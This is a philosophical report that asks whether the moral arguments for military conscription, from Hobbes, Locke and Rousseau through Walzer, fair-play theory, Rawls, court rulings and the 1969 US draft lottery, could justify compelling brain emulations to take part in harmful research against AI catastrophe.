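# Military conscription as a precedent for compelling emulated people to serve in research against AI catastrophe

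## What conscription demands and what emulation research would demand

Conscription, or the draft, legally compels people to serve in the armed forces and punishes those who refuse. A state that uses it claims the power to make citizens who have committed no crime risk death to defend the community, and philosophers disagree about whether anything justifies that power. If something does, the same justification may also apply to purposes other than war.

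The precedent of military conscription might extend to research on emulations. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain function closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human being, but some researchers think emulated people could help to prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or lasting loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Developing and improving emulations would probably involve experiments that harm some of them. The question is whether a state that may send a conscript to the front may also compel an emulation to undergo those experiments.

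### Conscription in peace and in war

Conscription covers two rather different practices. In peacetime, a state calls up young people for some months of training and then usually sends them home as reservists. In wartime, it may send them to fight. Arnet (2024), in *The Ethics of Conscription*, distinguishes Russia and Ukraine, which draft to sustain a war, from Latvia, Serbia and Germany, which had restored or were considering a general duty to serve. Arnet adds that both practices rest on the claim that a government may send citizens to fight and die without their consent. In peacetime, though, conscripts mostly lose time and liberty, and the government would act on that claim only in a war.

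Compulsory peacetime service is common, but there seems to be no firm count. Patrika's *Mandatory Military Service* (2025) gives a range of 60 to 80 countries. Operation Military Kids' *85 Countries With Required Military Service (2026 List)* counts more by including states whose laws only authorize a draft. NATO's figures are clearer. According to Dengi.ua's *Conscription and Troop Strength*, 21 of the 32 members have abolished compulsory service and Iceland has no army, which leaves ten with conscription. Conscription is expanding in Europe. *Military conscription is making a comeback in Europe* (Gaudiaut, 2025) dates the draft's return to 2015 in Lithuania, 2017 in Sweden and 2024 in Latvia. Vision of Humanity's *Conscription’s return* reports that Croatia followed in January 2026 for men aged 19 to 29, and that Denmark now requires women to register and has lengthened service from four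 months to eleven.

Compulsion to fight in a war is much rarer, and Ukraine is the clearest current case. Under martial law, nearly all its men aged 25 to 60 are liable for mobilization, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi, and the government has lowered the draft age from 27 to 25 to draft more men. Russia calls up men aged 18 to 30 twice a year and also recruits large numbers of paid contract soldiers for the war. The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, but men who fail to register for a possible draft can face up to five years in federal prison, according to Forces News. A rule the government unveiled in April 2026 would make registration automatic.

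### How brain emulation would work

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), an early and much-cited survey of the technology's moral problems, describes emulation in three steps: scan a particular brain in detail, construct a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains what each step currently involves.

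Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A connectome does not show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers also want recordings of the same brain's activity while it was alive. To run the model, they assign equations to the neurons and synapses, tune the equations to the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

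Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none to retrieve.

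By 2025 researchers had complete connectomes only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Their largest human sample at that resolution was about one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody had recorded the activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, but acknowledges that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is still not possible.

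The most publicized attempt to run such a map came in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The simulated fly found food, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger, and that the engineers chose by hand how signals from the brain would move the body.

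The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington trained a model of a worm's nervous system to make the same kind of fly body walk. This suggests that lifelike walking is weak evidence of a copied brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to the magazine that the company's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly."

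Forecasts for human emulation are correspondingly long. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human being. Eon has a faster schedule, with a mouse brain due within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A Stanford team plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but it will spend five years collecting training data for its model, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model that learned to predict such data would still be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, unless it also reproduced the causes behind the data.

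### Emulation as a strategy for AI safety

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gives two reasons why someone worried about AI might want to emulate people. It is difficult to give a powerful artificial mind goals that leave room for human beings, but an emulation would already have human goals. An emulation is also a "relatively known quantity", so people could design safety measures for it in advance.

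The second consideration is time. Suppose one country reaches emulation first and leads its rivals in AI by four years, the lead the United States had over the next country to build an atomic bomb. If its hardware runs emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, each could do four thousand years of thinking in that time about how to build advanced AI safely. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) points out that many copies of one emulated person could also work on the same problem, with perfect records of every past experiment.

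Salamon also mentions a kind of control that no employer of biological people has. An operator could test an emulated person, restart them and test again, or save a copy when the person was most productive and return to it whenever their mood changed. Salamon allows that moral objections might rule this out. The concession matters because part of the appeal of emulations as a safety measure is how much others could do to them.

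Salamon has some doubts about the strategy. Better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would bring emulation closer, but they would also hasten AI that borrows from the brain without copying anyone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations must come before whole ones and would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* considers human emulation likely this century unless other forms of AI come first. The Allen Institute's "few decades" leaves plenty of time for that, and if it happens, emulated researchers will arrive too late to make the first advanced systems safe.

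### What the research might do to its subjects

From here on, this report assumes that an emulation has the moral status of a person. Sandberg recommends something close to this as a precaution, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Because it is hard to prove whether software suffers, he would have researchers presume that an emulation may have whatever mental life its original had, and treat it accordingly. The assumption could be false. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons. If it does, an ordinary emulation might have no experiences, and the case for worrying about its conscription would be far weaker.

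The scanned person is the biological human whose brain was copied. An emulated subject is an emulation that researchers experiment on, for example by altering, pausing, copying or deleting it. Compulsory research participation means being made a research subject by law or force, without a free choice to decline.

The earliest subjects would probably fare worst. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an interview with Sandberg about the 2014 paper, includes the warning that flawed scans might yield brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of." Researchers might have no right to switch such a subject off, and it is unclear whether they could store it while they tried to make a better one. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg raised a harder case, in which an emulation might have rights but a life not worth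 living, or be unable to say what it wants. Such cases are more than a remote worry because developers normally try many versions of a model and keep the best. The Carboncopies foundation lists discarding imperfect emulations during that selection among the field's ethical problems.

A subject that ran well would face other risks. Enhancement means changing a working mind, and Salamon warns that once editing starts, brains "can become inhuman fast." Such an experiment might leave the subject with a different character. Distress could be a side effect of a bad run or the thing under study. Operators could also pause a subject, or run it so slowly that it lost touch with everyone outside, which is why Sandberg asks whether emulations should have a right to live in real time.

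Emulation research could also involve deletion. Sandberg observes that death for a human being always means the irreversible end of experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup would lose only what had happened since the backup was made, a "partial death" that may be less bad. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation could rightly volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment on those terms. Conscripting one would be even harder to judge.

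The subject might be unable to prevent any of this, or even to know about it. Anyone with access to the system could erase, change or undetectably copy an emulation. Chomanski compares this dependence to that of very small children, except that the subject would have an adult's mind and might remain dependent for its whole existence. The Gizmodo article proposes a list of rights for conscious emulations, including the right not to be experimented upon. A state that accepted that right without exceptions could not conscript emulated subjects for research.

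### The argument from precedent

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both building systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Harmful research on emulations would risk mistreating them in order to avoid the threat to humanity. A defender of compulsion might reply that states have long accepted a similar trade when they drafted soldiers. Little has been published on this exact question, so the following argument was constructed for this report and does not come from any single author.

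1. A state may compel people to risk death when the community's survival requires it.
2. An AI catastrophe threatens the community's survival at least as gravely as war does.
3. Averting that catastrophe requires the research.
4. Emulated subjects stand to the community as conscripts do.
5. Being a research subject is relevantly like serving as a soldier.

Therefore a state may compel emulated subjects to take part in the research.

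Arguments from precedent are common in applied ethics. Chomanski, following the philosopher Michael Huemer, describes the usual method as starting from a case on which nearly everyone has the same clear view and drawing a parallel to a disputed one. Such an argument can fail because the precedent is unjustified or because the two cases differ in a way that matters.

Conscription is a shaky starting point by Huemer's standard, because there is no shared view of it. Arnet raises the possibility that it is often just "a government tactic in need of a moral fig leaf." The number of countries with a draft shows how many states claim the power to conscript, but not whether they may rightly use it. Most of those countries are also training people in peacetime, whereas the first premise concerns compelling people to risk death when survival is at stake. The relevant precedent is therefore a wartime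 mobilization such as Ukraine's, and Denmark's eleven months of service has little bearing on the premise.

Conscripted soldiers and emulations differ in many ways, but most of the differences do not weaken the argument. For example, it does not matter by itself that a soldier has a body and an emulation runs on a server. A difference matters when the justification for conscription depends on the missing feature. If citizens owe military service in return for what the state has given them, it matters a great deal that an emulation first run last week in a laboratory may have received nothing. If they owe it because they can save lives, the emulation's history hardly matters, and the main questions are whether the research would save anyone and how much it would burden the subject. The fourth and fifth premises therefore have no fixed meaning until somebody says why conscription is justified.

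The argument can also count against conscription. If someone finds the conclusion intolerable, accepts the second and third premises, and finds no relevant difference between the soldier and the emulated subject, they have a reason to doubt that the state may conscript the soldier.

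## The view that citizens owe military service under the social contract

Social contract theories derive citizens' duties from an agreement to live under a common government. According to *International Relations, Obligation, War* (Baron 2008), some theory of consent is still the most common defense of political obligation, a moral duty to obey the laws of one's own state because they are its laws. Consent theories appeal partly because citizens who have agreed to the law obey only their own will when they follow it. On this view, a conscript who serves is keeping an agreement, even if he serves unwillingly. But in these theories people make the agreement largely to stay alive, and it is not obvious how it could oblige anyone to die.

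### Hobbes on refusing to fight

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes argues that without a government people would be perpetually at war with their neighbors, and that they escape this by submitting to a sovereign, either a monarch or an assembly. In Chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he works out which of the sovereign's commands a subject may refuse "without injustice."

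Hobbes reasons that everyone is free by nature, so a person's duties can come only from something he has done. The relevant act is submission to the sovereign, but there are limits to what anyone can submit to. A promise not to defend one's own body is void, so a subject may disobey an order to kill or wound himself, or to go without food, air or medicine, even if a court has justly condemned him.

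Hobbes also argues that submitting to a sovereign does not in itself oblige a subject to kill himself or anyone else on command. The subject authorizes whatever the sovereign does, which Hobbes compares to saying "kill me, or my fellow, if you please," but he does not promise "I will kill myself, or my fellow." A duty to do something dangerous must therefore come from the purpose of the agreement, which was peace at home and defense against a common enemy. The subject may refuse a dangerous order unless refusing would defeat that purpose.

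This excuses many people from fighting. For Hobbes, a man who sends an able substitute has not deserted the commonwealth. Hobbes also allows for "natural timorousness" in both women and men, and he regards soldiers who run from battle out of fear as dishonorable but not unjust. The sovereign may still execute a man for refusing to fight. Hobbes sees no contradiction, because the subject authorized the punishment without promising to fight.

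Hobbes thus gives the state a right to conscript without giving most subjects a duty to serve. A Hobbesian could argue that the state does emulated people no injustice by compelling them to serve, but would also have to accept that they do no injustice by resisting or escaping.

There are two exceptions. A man who enlists or takes recruitment money can no longer use timidity as an excuse, and he must go to the battle and stay until his captain lets him leave. And when defending the commonwealth takes everyone who can bear arms, they must all fight, because otherwise founding the commonwealth would have been pointless.

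The exception for enlisted men is partly consistent with Hobbes's premises, because a recruit has done something that could create a duty. But if a promise not to defend one's body is void, a promise to stand under fire when running is the only way to survive seems void too. Hobbes could answer that the recruit accepted a risk of death, which is different from agreeing to die. That answer works for an ordinary battle but fails as the risk approaches certainty, and an army depends on soldiers obeying some orders that will almost certainly kill them.

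The emergency exception is harder to defend. In its course notes on the chapter, Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects* ranks the outcomes for a single soldier who cares about his own survival:

| | The army fights | The army runs away |
|---|---|---|
| **He fights** | Second best | Worst |
| **He runs away** | Best | Third best |

Each soldier does better by running, whatever the others do, so the army dissolves and everyone gets the third-best outcome when they could have had the second-best. The table has the same structure as the one in the notes for the state of nature, where each person does better by attacking first. Hobbes's remedy for the state of nature was a sovereign with the power to punish, and it would also work for the army. If deserters face execution, running is no longer the best choice, and every soldier could welcome the threat beforehand because it stops the others from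 running.

That is a good argument for punishing desertion, but a weaker one for saying that a particular man has a duty to stay. By Hobbes's own test, he may refuse unless his refusal would defeat the purpose of the state, and one man's absence rarely decides a war. Hobbes limits the exception to times when defense needs everybody, so perhaps he imagined a case in which each refusal might matter. Few wars are like that, and even Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, does not draft men under 25.

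Hobbes may have noticed the gap himself. In the closing chapter of *Leviathan*, *A Review, and Conclusion*, he adds a law of nature requiring everyone to do what they can in war to protect the authority that protects them in peace. He argues that nobody can consistently claim both a right to preserve his own body and a right to destroy the person whose strength preserves it. But a man who stays at home is only failing to help the sovereign, not destroying him.

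The added law also has a limit, because Hobbes holds that a subject's obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect him. An ordinary subject may submit to an enemy once that enemy controls his means of life. A soldier may not submit until his own side can no longer keep an army in the field or feed him.

Sheridan's *Resisting the Scaffold* (2011) notes that many commentators have seen the right of self-preservation as a possibly fatal limit on the authority of Hobbes's sovereign. One of them, Howard Warrender, concluded that subjects ultimately decide for themselves when their obligation ends, which would make it very hard for a government to plan a war.

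### Locke's soldier and Rousseau's citizen

John Locke's best-known remark on military service comes from an argument about taxes in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he tries to show that even absolute power has limits. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where he is almost sure to die, and a general may hang him for desertion, but neither may take any of his property. Locke reasons that soldiers must obey so that the army can preserve everyone else, and taking their property does not serve that purpose.

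Locke allows the state to tax citizens when the majority or its representatives consent, so he does not hold that it may take a citizen's life but not his money. The passage concerns what officers may do to someone already in the army, and does not explain how the state may put him there.

What explanation Locke has comes a little earlier. People who enter a political society agree to lend their "natural force" to the government as the law requires, and Locke considers this to be just, since the other members do the same. This reason is close to the view that service is a fair share of a common burden. He also says that nobody can transfer a power he does not have. Since no one has arbitrary power over his own life, a legislature can never acquire a right to destroy its subjects.

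Locke seems to base a government's power to send soldiers toward a cannon on the law of nature, which gives each person power to preserve himself "and the rest of mankind." A person can hand over the power to risk his life for others because he already has it. This gives Locke a firmer basis for military service than Hobbes has, since preserving other people is part of the social contract's purpose. That purpose also limits what a commander may order. In emulation research, the same limit would forbid harming a subject unless the preservation of others required it.

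Jean-Jacques Rousseau addresses the same puzzle about transferring a right over one's life in *The Right of Life and Death*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He argues that everyone has a right to risk his life to save it, and that nobody accuses a man of suicide for jumping from a window to escape a fire. The parties to the contract want to preserve their lives, and whoever wants the end must accept the means, including "some risks, and even some losses." Rousseau concludes that someone who wants others to protect him at risk to themselves should be ready to die for them when necessary.

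Rousseau goes further and argues that the citizen no longer judges which dangers he must face. If the government decides that the state needs his death, he must accept it, because he has lived in security only on that condition. In Rousseau's view, the citizen's life is now "a gift made conditionally by the State" as well as a bounty of nature.

Rousseau's example of a man jumping from a burning house only partly supports the claim that a citizen must die when his government tells him to. The man chooses to jump because he expects a better chance of living, whereas the citizen has no choice and can't expect to survive. Rousseau's comparison with capital punishment is more helpful. He argues that people accept the death penalty to protect themselves from murderers, and that none of them expects to hang. Similarly, someone might accept liability for military service because it makes him safer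 on the whole, without knowing whether he will ever have to fight.

This argument justifies the policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. The comparison between execution and conscription is still imperfect, since a citizen can avoid execution by not killing anyone but has no similar way to avoid a draft. The argument about the conditional gift depends on how much security the person has had.

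### Walzer on what a shared life adds

The political theorist Michael Walzer returned to these texts during the Vietnam War. In "The Obligation to Die for the State," published in his book *Obligations* (1970), he argues that a state founded only on self-preservation cannot ask anyone to die for it. Someone who joins such a state to stay alive defeats his purpose by dying for it, even if his death saves his fellow citizens, because their survival was not his reason for joining. Browning (2023) observes in *Hegel on death and war* that, for Hobbes, political association does not change people's fundamental drives. On that view, a citizen facing a cannon has the same reason to run that he had before there was a state.

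Rousseau's citizens may have more to defend than Hobbes's subjects do. They govern themselves and live a common life, which Walzer accepts may include moral goods that a person could have a duty to die for. Hobbes says that a captured subject may submit in return for his life and liberty. But if a conqueror would spare the population, citizens who value governing themselves could still have a reason to fight on, even though surrender would be safer.

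Yet Walzer rejects Rousseau's view that the state may decide who must die. He thinks the existence of such goods does not prove that any particular man has a duty to die for them, unless the man himself has said that he does. He admits that this comes close to saying that only people who believe they have a duty to die have one. A shared political life can therefore explain a citizen's willingness to die, but it gives the state no obvious claim on a citizen who is unwilling.

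Baron's survey of the problem, *Dying for the state* (2010), finds Walzer's account unsatisfying. Walzer presents acceptance of the duty as part of choosing to live as a citizen, but Baron rightly objects that Walzer does not explain why good citizenship should include readiness to die, or why it would give a government the power to demand that readiness. Baron also objects that Walzer's conclusion would make the Vietnam draft just. This seems mistaken, because if the duty depends on a man's own acceptance of it, those who rejected the war had no such duty.

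Walzer took a similar position in his other writing from the period. *Citizenship, War, and the Origins of International Ethics in American Political Philosophy* (Forrester, 2014) reports that he opposed conscription except in emergencies. He held that a duty to serve follows from taking part in democratic politics, but only if the decision to go to war was itself democratic, which he did not think was true of Vietnam.

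More broadly, Baron complains that theorists of just war, the main body of thought about the ethics of war, have stopped asking why anyone must risk death for a state. They write a great deal about when soldiers may kill. Earlier writers in the tradition had to address why people must risk death, because a ruler who sent men to war might be endangering souls, including his own. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas answered that subjects must obey a proper authority, and they tried to explain what made an authority proper.

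Baron argues that modern theorists kept the requirement of proper authority but came to equate that authority with the state. Once they had assumed that states may wage war, it seemed to follow that states may send people to fight. International law encouraged this thinking because its modern rules distinguish aggression from self-defense but do not address what entitles a state to its own citizens' lives.

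If Baron is right, the wide acceptance of conscription is weaker evidence than it looks. The first premise of the argument from precedent is that a state may compel people to risk death when survival requires it, and this may seem plausible partly because people have long been used to conscription.

### Whether conscripts have agreed to anything

Most conscripts never promised to fight. They grew up in a country and were called up when they reached a certain age. Locke argues that their ancestors could not have promised for them, because a father cannot bind his son by any agreement. In his view, each person consents separately on coming of age, so people don't notice it happening and conclude that they were born subjects.

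Citizens supposedly give tacit consent, meaning agreement shown by conduct instead of words. Hobbes sees a sign of it in living openly under a government's protection, and Locke in owning land, lodging somewhere for a week or just traveling on the highway. Locke holds that anyone who does these things must obey the law as fully as everyone else for as long as he does them, so if that duty covered draft laws, a state could conscript a tourist.

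Locke qualifies this result in two ways. Someone who has consented only tacitly is no longer obligated once he gives up his property and leaves. And living quietly under a country's laws does not make a person a member of it, because only an express promise can. But these qualifications also weaken the case for drafting natives. Most of them have made no express promise either, and many could not realistically leave. If a government at war forbids men of draft age to leave, the fact that they stay is not evidence that they have consented.

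Walzer drew a similar conclusion about the United States in a 1967 paper that Forrester discusses. He based military duty on express consent, and he thought many modern citizens were morally much closer to resident foreigners than to full members of a democracy. For these citizens, he wrote, conscription outside an emergency "is nothing more than impressment."

Even a citizen who has clearly consented to something may not have consented to military service. Voting and paying taxes show some acceptance of the government, but that is far less than agreeing to die whenever it decides on a war. Horowitz (1970), in *Obligations Essays on Disobedience War and Citizenship*, a review of Walzer's book, raises this problem against consent theory in general, objecting that Walzer does not make clear what a person has consented to or whether he can withdraw his consent. A theory modeled on contracts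 should settle both points. The second had practical importance for the young men Horowitz was counseling, who wanted to avoid the draft.

Baron points out that some volunteers enlist because they cannot otherwise afford university, or to stay out of jail, and that once in the army they go to whatever war the government chooses. If their consent is doubtful, a conscript's is much more so, because volunteers at least signed up.

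Immanuel Kant saw the difficulty but did not resolve it. He asked what right a state has to use its subjects in a war and risk their lives, and whether the decision to go depends on their own judgment. As Baron reads him, Kant thinks that each person must have the chance to consent, yet he also tells subjects to obey the sovereign. A government that relies on consent to justify military service gives up that justification if it doesn't wait for everyone to consent, but it may lose the war if it waits.

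### The contract theorist's reply

A contract theorist can respond that what matters is whether people ought to agree to the arrangement, and that nobody ever thought the agreement was a historical event. Baron discusses a version by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who argued in 1965 that a legitimate government is one to which its subjects ought to consent. In her view, people have a duty to consent to a just government, and their duty to obey it does not come from having consented.

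Hypothetical consent covers the conscript who never promised anything. But unlike an actual promise, a hypothetical one cannot bind him to terms he would have done better to refuse, because he never made it. If I would have sold my house for a fair offer last year, it does not follow that a buyer may take it today and leave the money. In Pitkin's argument, the government's justice creates the duty, and consent adds little. We would still need to know why a just government may demand a life when there are many other things it may not demand.

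The most promising answer uses the case of the soldiers in the table. It starts from a hypothetical in which citizens choose rules for their common defense before any of them knows who will be young and fit when an enemy attacks. If they rely on volunteers, too few may come forward, and everyone may lose their freedom or their lives. A draft that applies to all of them would expose each to some risk of dying in battle but could improve everyone's overall prospects. Someone who is later drafted cannot fairly object that the rule turned out badly for him, since he would have wanted it to bind the others.

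The contract theorist John Rawls gave a limited defense of conscription. He asked what principles people would choose for their society without knowing their own place in it, and gave liberty priority among them. Forrester explains that because conscription interferes with liberty, this theory could justify it only in a national emergency that threatened everyone's liberty. Rawls endorsed a 1966 proposal for a volunteer force in peacetime and a universal draft, or possibly a lottery, in critical times.

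This reply is the best form of the contract argument. It bases the duty to serve on fair terms instead of a promise, so a conscript might owe service that he never promised. The terms are fair only if they leave each person with better prospects than he would have had without the draft, and if the risk falls on people who also stood to gain from the protection. A draft that always took the sons of the poor would fail that test, even in a war of survival.

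The same would be true of a program that created emulations solely to experiment on them, because they would never have been in the position of citizens who might or might not have to serve. The reply would be stronger if an emulation already lived in the community and faced the same chance of selection as everyone else, but the program's terms would still have to be acceptable to a person who did not yet know who would go into the laboratory.

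## The view that military service is a fair share of a common burden

Locke argued that people should lend their strength to the government partly because the other members of society do the same. The fair-play principle builds on this idea, holding that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens, even if they never promised anything.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart first stated the principle clearly in 1955. He wrote that when people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they acquire "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited." On this view, a man who dodges the draft wrongs the people who served, and the state acts on their behalf when it forces him to serve.

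The fair-play principle helps with the problem Hobbes left open, that a single refusal seldom changes the outcome of a war. Klosko, Keren and Nyikos (2003), in *Political Obligation and Military Service in Three Countries*, make the same point about taxes. A citizen who withholds her taxes does society no noticeable damage, and she might even do more good by giving the money to a worthy cause. Under the fair-play principle, she is still free-riding on the people who paid, which is unfair to them whatever the consequences.

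### Benefits that nobody can refuse

The principle works best when people can choose whether to take the benefit. The political theorist George Klosko gives the example of neighbors who dig a well. They can keep an outsider away from the water, so if he wants to drink, he should help with the work. But an army that keeps invaders out protects everyone in the territory, including people who never asked for protection.

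John Rawls came to think this difference ruled out fair play as a general basis for political obligation. He had defended the principle in the 1960s but later held that people owe a scheme nothing unless they have voluntarily accepted its benefits, and most citizens never do anything that counts as accepting national defense.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same objection in 1974. He imagined that your neighbors set up a public address system and each give up a day to run the broadcasts. Nozick thought you would not have to take over when your day came, even if you had enjoyed listening. He also asked whether someone who won't take a turn sweeping the street must "imagine dirt" as he crosses it, so as not to benefit from the others' work. His general point was that nobody may give people benefits and then "demand (or seize) payment."

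Klosko (1987) replies in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* that Nozick's examples involve benefits people can easily do without. He imagines a small country whose neighbors have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The country sets up compulsory military service for men and women, followed by years of reserve duty. One man would rather not serve, and enough others do to keep him alive. Klosko thinks this man clearly ought to do his part, even though he never agreed to the scheme, unless he has an excuse, which might be bad health or a conscientious objection.

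Klosko sets three conditions for goods that nobody can avoid receiving. The good must be worth the burden of providing it, everyone must need it for an acceptable life, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. Protection from massacre clearly meets the second condition, but street sweeping does not.

Klosko acknowledges in a later paper, *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, that a large benefit does not always create a debt. For example, if a woman who will die without a new kidney refuses a transplant, and doctors sedate her and perform it anyway, she owes nothing to the organ-sharing scheme that supplied the kidney. This raises the question of why a citizen can't also decline national defense.

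Klosko answers that the patient would normally die if she refused treatment, so we have reason to believe she means it. A citizen who declines national defense still gets it, which gives him a motive to lie. Klosko therefore proposes an "alternative test" in which the citizen must explain how he would cope if refusing did end his protection. A pacifist who would rather face an invasion than have soldiers kill for him might pass.

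The test is a good way to catch bluffers. It is less helpful with someone who wants to be defended but thinks infantry service is too much to ask in return. Klosko does not discuss emulations, but some might pass his test more easily than any soldier could. A subject whose whole existence consisted of painful experiments could sincerely say that it would rather risk an AI catastrophe.

### How three countries' courts defend the draft

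To find out which moral arguments states themselves rely on, Klosko, Keren and Nyikos read the main high-court decisions on military service in the United States, Germany and Israel. They reasoned that senior judges are well informed, have time to think and usually have no personal stake in the case. Draft cases are useful because the burden is so heavy that judges feel a need to justify it.

In *Arver v. United States* (1918), the main American case, the Supreme Court upheld the draft for the First World War. It quoted Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776, under which everyone has a right to protection and must therefore "contribute his proportion toward the expense of that protection." In 1974 Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly that the state can protect its citizens only with their help, so each must do his part. The German court later applied this idea in favor of two men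 who became conscientious objectors after completing fifteen months in the army. The law required five more months of civilian service from them because objectors normally served twenty, and the court held that this violated the equality of civic burdens.

Israeli judges mostly argued from national security. In 1986 their Supreme Court upheld the exemption of religious students in an eighty-page ruling. The court considered only how much the exemption weakened the army and never mentioned fairness. Klosko and colleagues explain this partly by Israel's size. In a small country under threat, exempting one man and everyone like him can do real damage, so a judge has less need to argue about free riders. By August 1997, 28,772 students had exemptions. When the court reconsidered the question, it ruled the arrangement illegal, and Chief Justice Aharon Barak wrote that all members of society ought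 to contribute equally to its security.

None of the three courts based the duty to serve on a promise or on gratitude. Klosko and colleagues count this as some support for the fair-play principle, though they admit that they studied only three countries and one area of law. The support is also weak because, as they acknowledge, judges assume the law is valid and so never have to answer someone who doubts that citizens owe the state anything.

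The Pennsylvania clause is also awkward for defenders of conscription, because it required a citizen to give his personal service "or an equivalent thereto." Under the fair-play principle, people must contribute, but defenders need a further argument to show that they must do so in person.

### Rawls's conditions

Although Rawls gave up fair play as a general account of why citizens must obey the law, he still regarded a draft as a way of sharing the burdens of defense. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that a draft must defend liberty, including the liberty of people in other countries, and that a state may not draft anyone to gain territory or wealth. He allows one indirect justification, that a conscript army may be less likely than a professional one to take part in unjust foreign adventures.

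Rawls also requires a draft to spread its risks more or less evenly among people over the course of their lives, with "no avoidable class bias" in choosing who serves, though he accepts that luck will still decide who gets hurt. He leaves more to the conscript's judgment than Rousseau did. A citizen may refuse to serve in a war whose aims are plainly unjust, or in one that his side keeps fighting by immoral means, and in bad enough cases he has a duty to refuse.

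Research to prevent an AI catastrophe could meet the first condition, since human extinction would end everyone's liberty. But Rawls tolerates the unequal luck of soldiers because he assumes that the danger comes from an unjustified outside attack that just institutions could not have prevented. That assumption may not hold for AI. If a country's own companies were building the dangerous systems with its permission, the government could restrict the companies. Drafting research subjects instead would make them bear the burden of a risk that other people had chosen to run. The case for a draft would be stronger if the systems were being built abroad and the government could not stop them.

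### The lottery of December 1969

The United States tried to make its draft fairer during the Vietnam War. Until then, local boards had decided whom to draft and whom to excuse. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) reports that the boards drafted poor men, Black men and men with only a high-school education at higher rates. According to the Selective Service System's *Changes From Vietnam to Now*, personal favoritism sometimes influenced the boards' decisions. President Lyndon Johnson proposed random selection in 1967, but Congress forbade it until 1969, when Richard Nixon persuaded lawmakers to allow it.

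On December 1, 1969, officials put 366 plastic capsules, one for each possible birthday, in a glass container and drew them by hand on live television. The first capsule drawn contained the date September 14, so every man born on that date between 1944 and 1950 received number 1. The Selective Service System's *Vietnam Lotteries* gives 195 as the highest number called from that drawing.

Within weeks, statisticians noticed that men born late in the year had tended to get the low numbers, which were called first. In a random draw, the average number for each month should be close to 183.5. January's average was 201.2 and December's was 121.5. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) shows that 109 of the 183 lowest numbers went to birthdays in the second half of the year and 74 to birthdays in the first half. A fair draw would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 2,000 tries.

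The likely cause was poor mixing. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, reproduces a newspaper account that the official in charge confirmed was basically correct. Two men loaded the capsules into a wooden box one month at a time, using a cardboard divider to push each new month in among the earlier ones. January's capsules were mixed this way eleven times and December's once. One of the men then shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Nobody stirred the capsules after they went into the bowl, and most people drew from the top.

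Officials had made much the same mistake in 1940, when no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. For the July 1970 lottery, they took advice from a group led by the statistician John Tukey, who recommended combining two random processes so that each would reduce the effect of any bias in the other. For example, if one person tosses a fair coin and another tosses a coin with two heads, the coins are still equally likely to match or differ. Starr finds no sign of bias in the 1970 draw.

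The deferments probably violated Rawls's condition more seriously than the bad mixing did. Birth month has little to do with social class, and nobody knew beforehand that December would be unlucky. According to History Is Now Magazine's *The Draft Lottery in the Vietnam War and Its Impact on America*, the lottery left the existing deferments and exemptions in place. Until Congress reformed the system in 1971, a full-time student who made satisfactory progress could stay out of the army until he was too old to be drafted. Better mixing would have made the draw fairer only to the men still subject to it.

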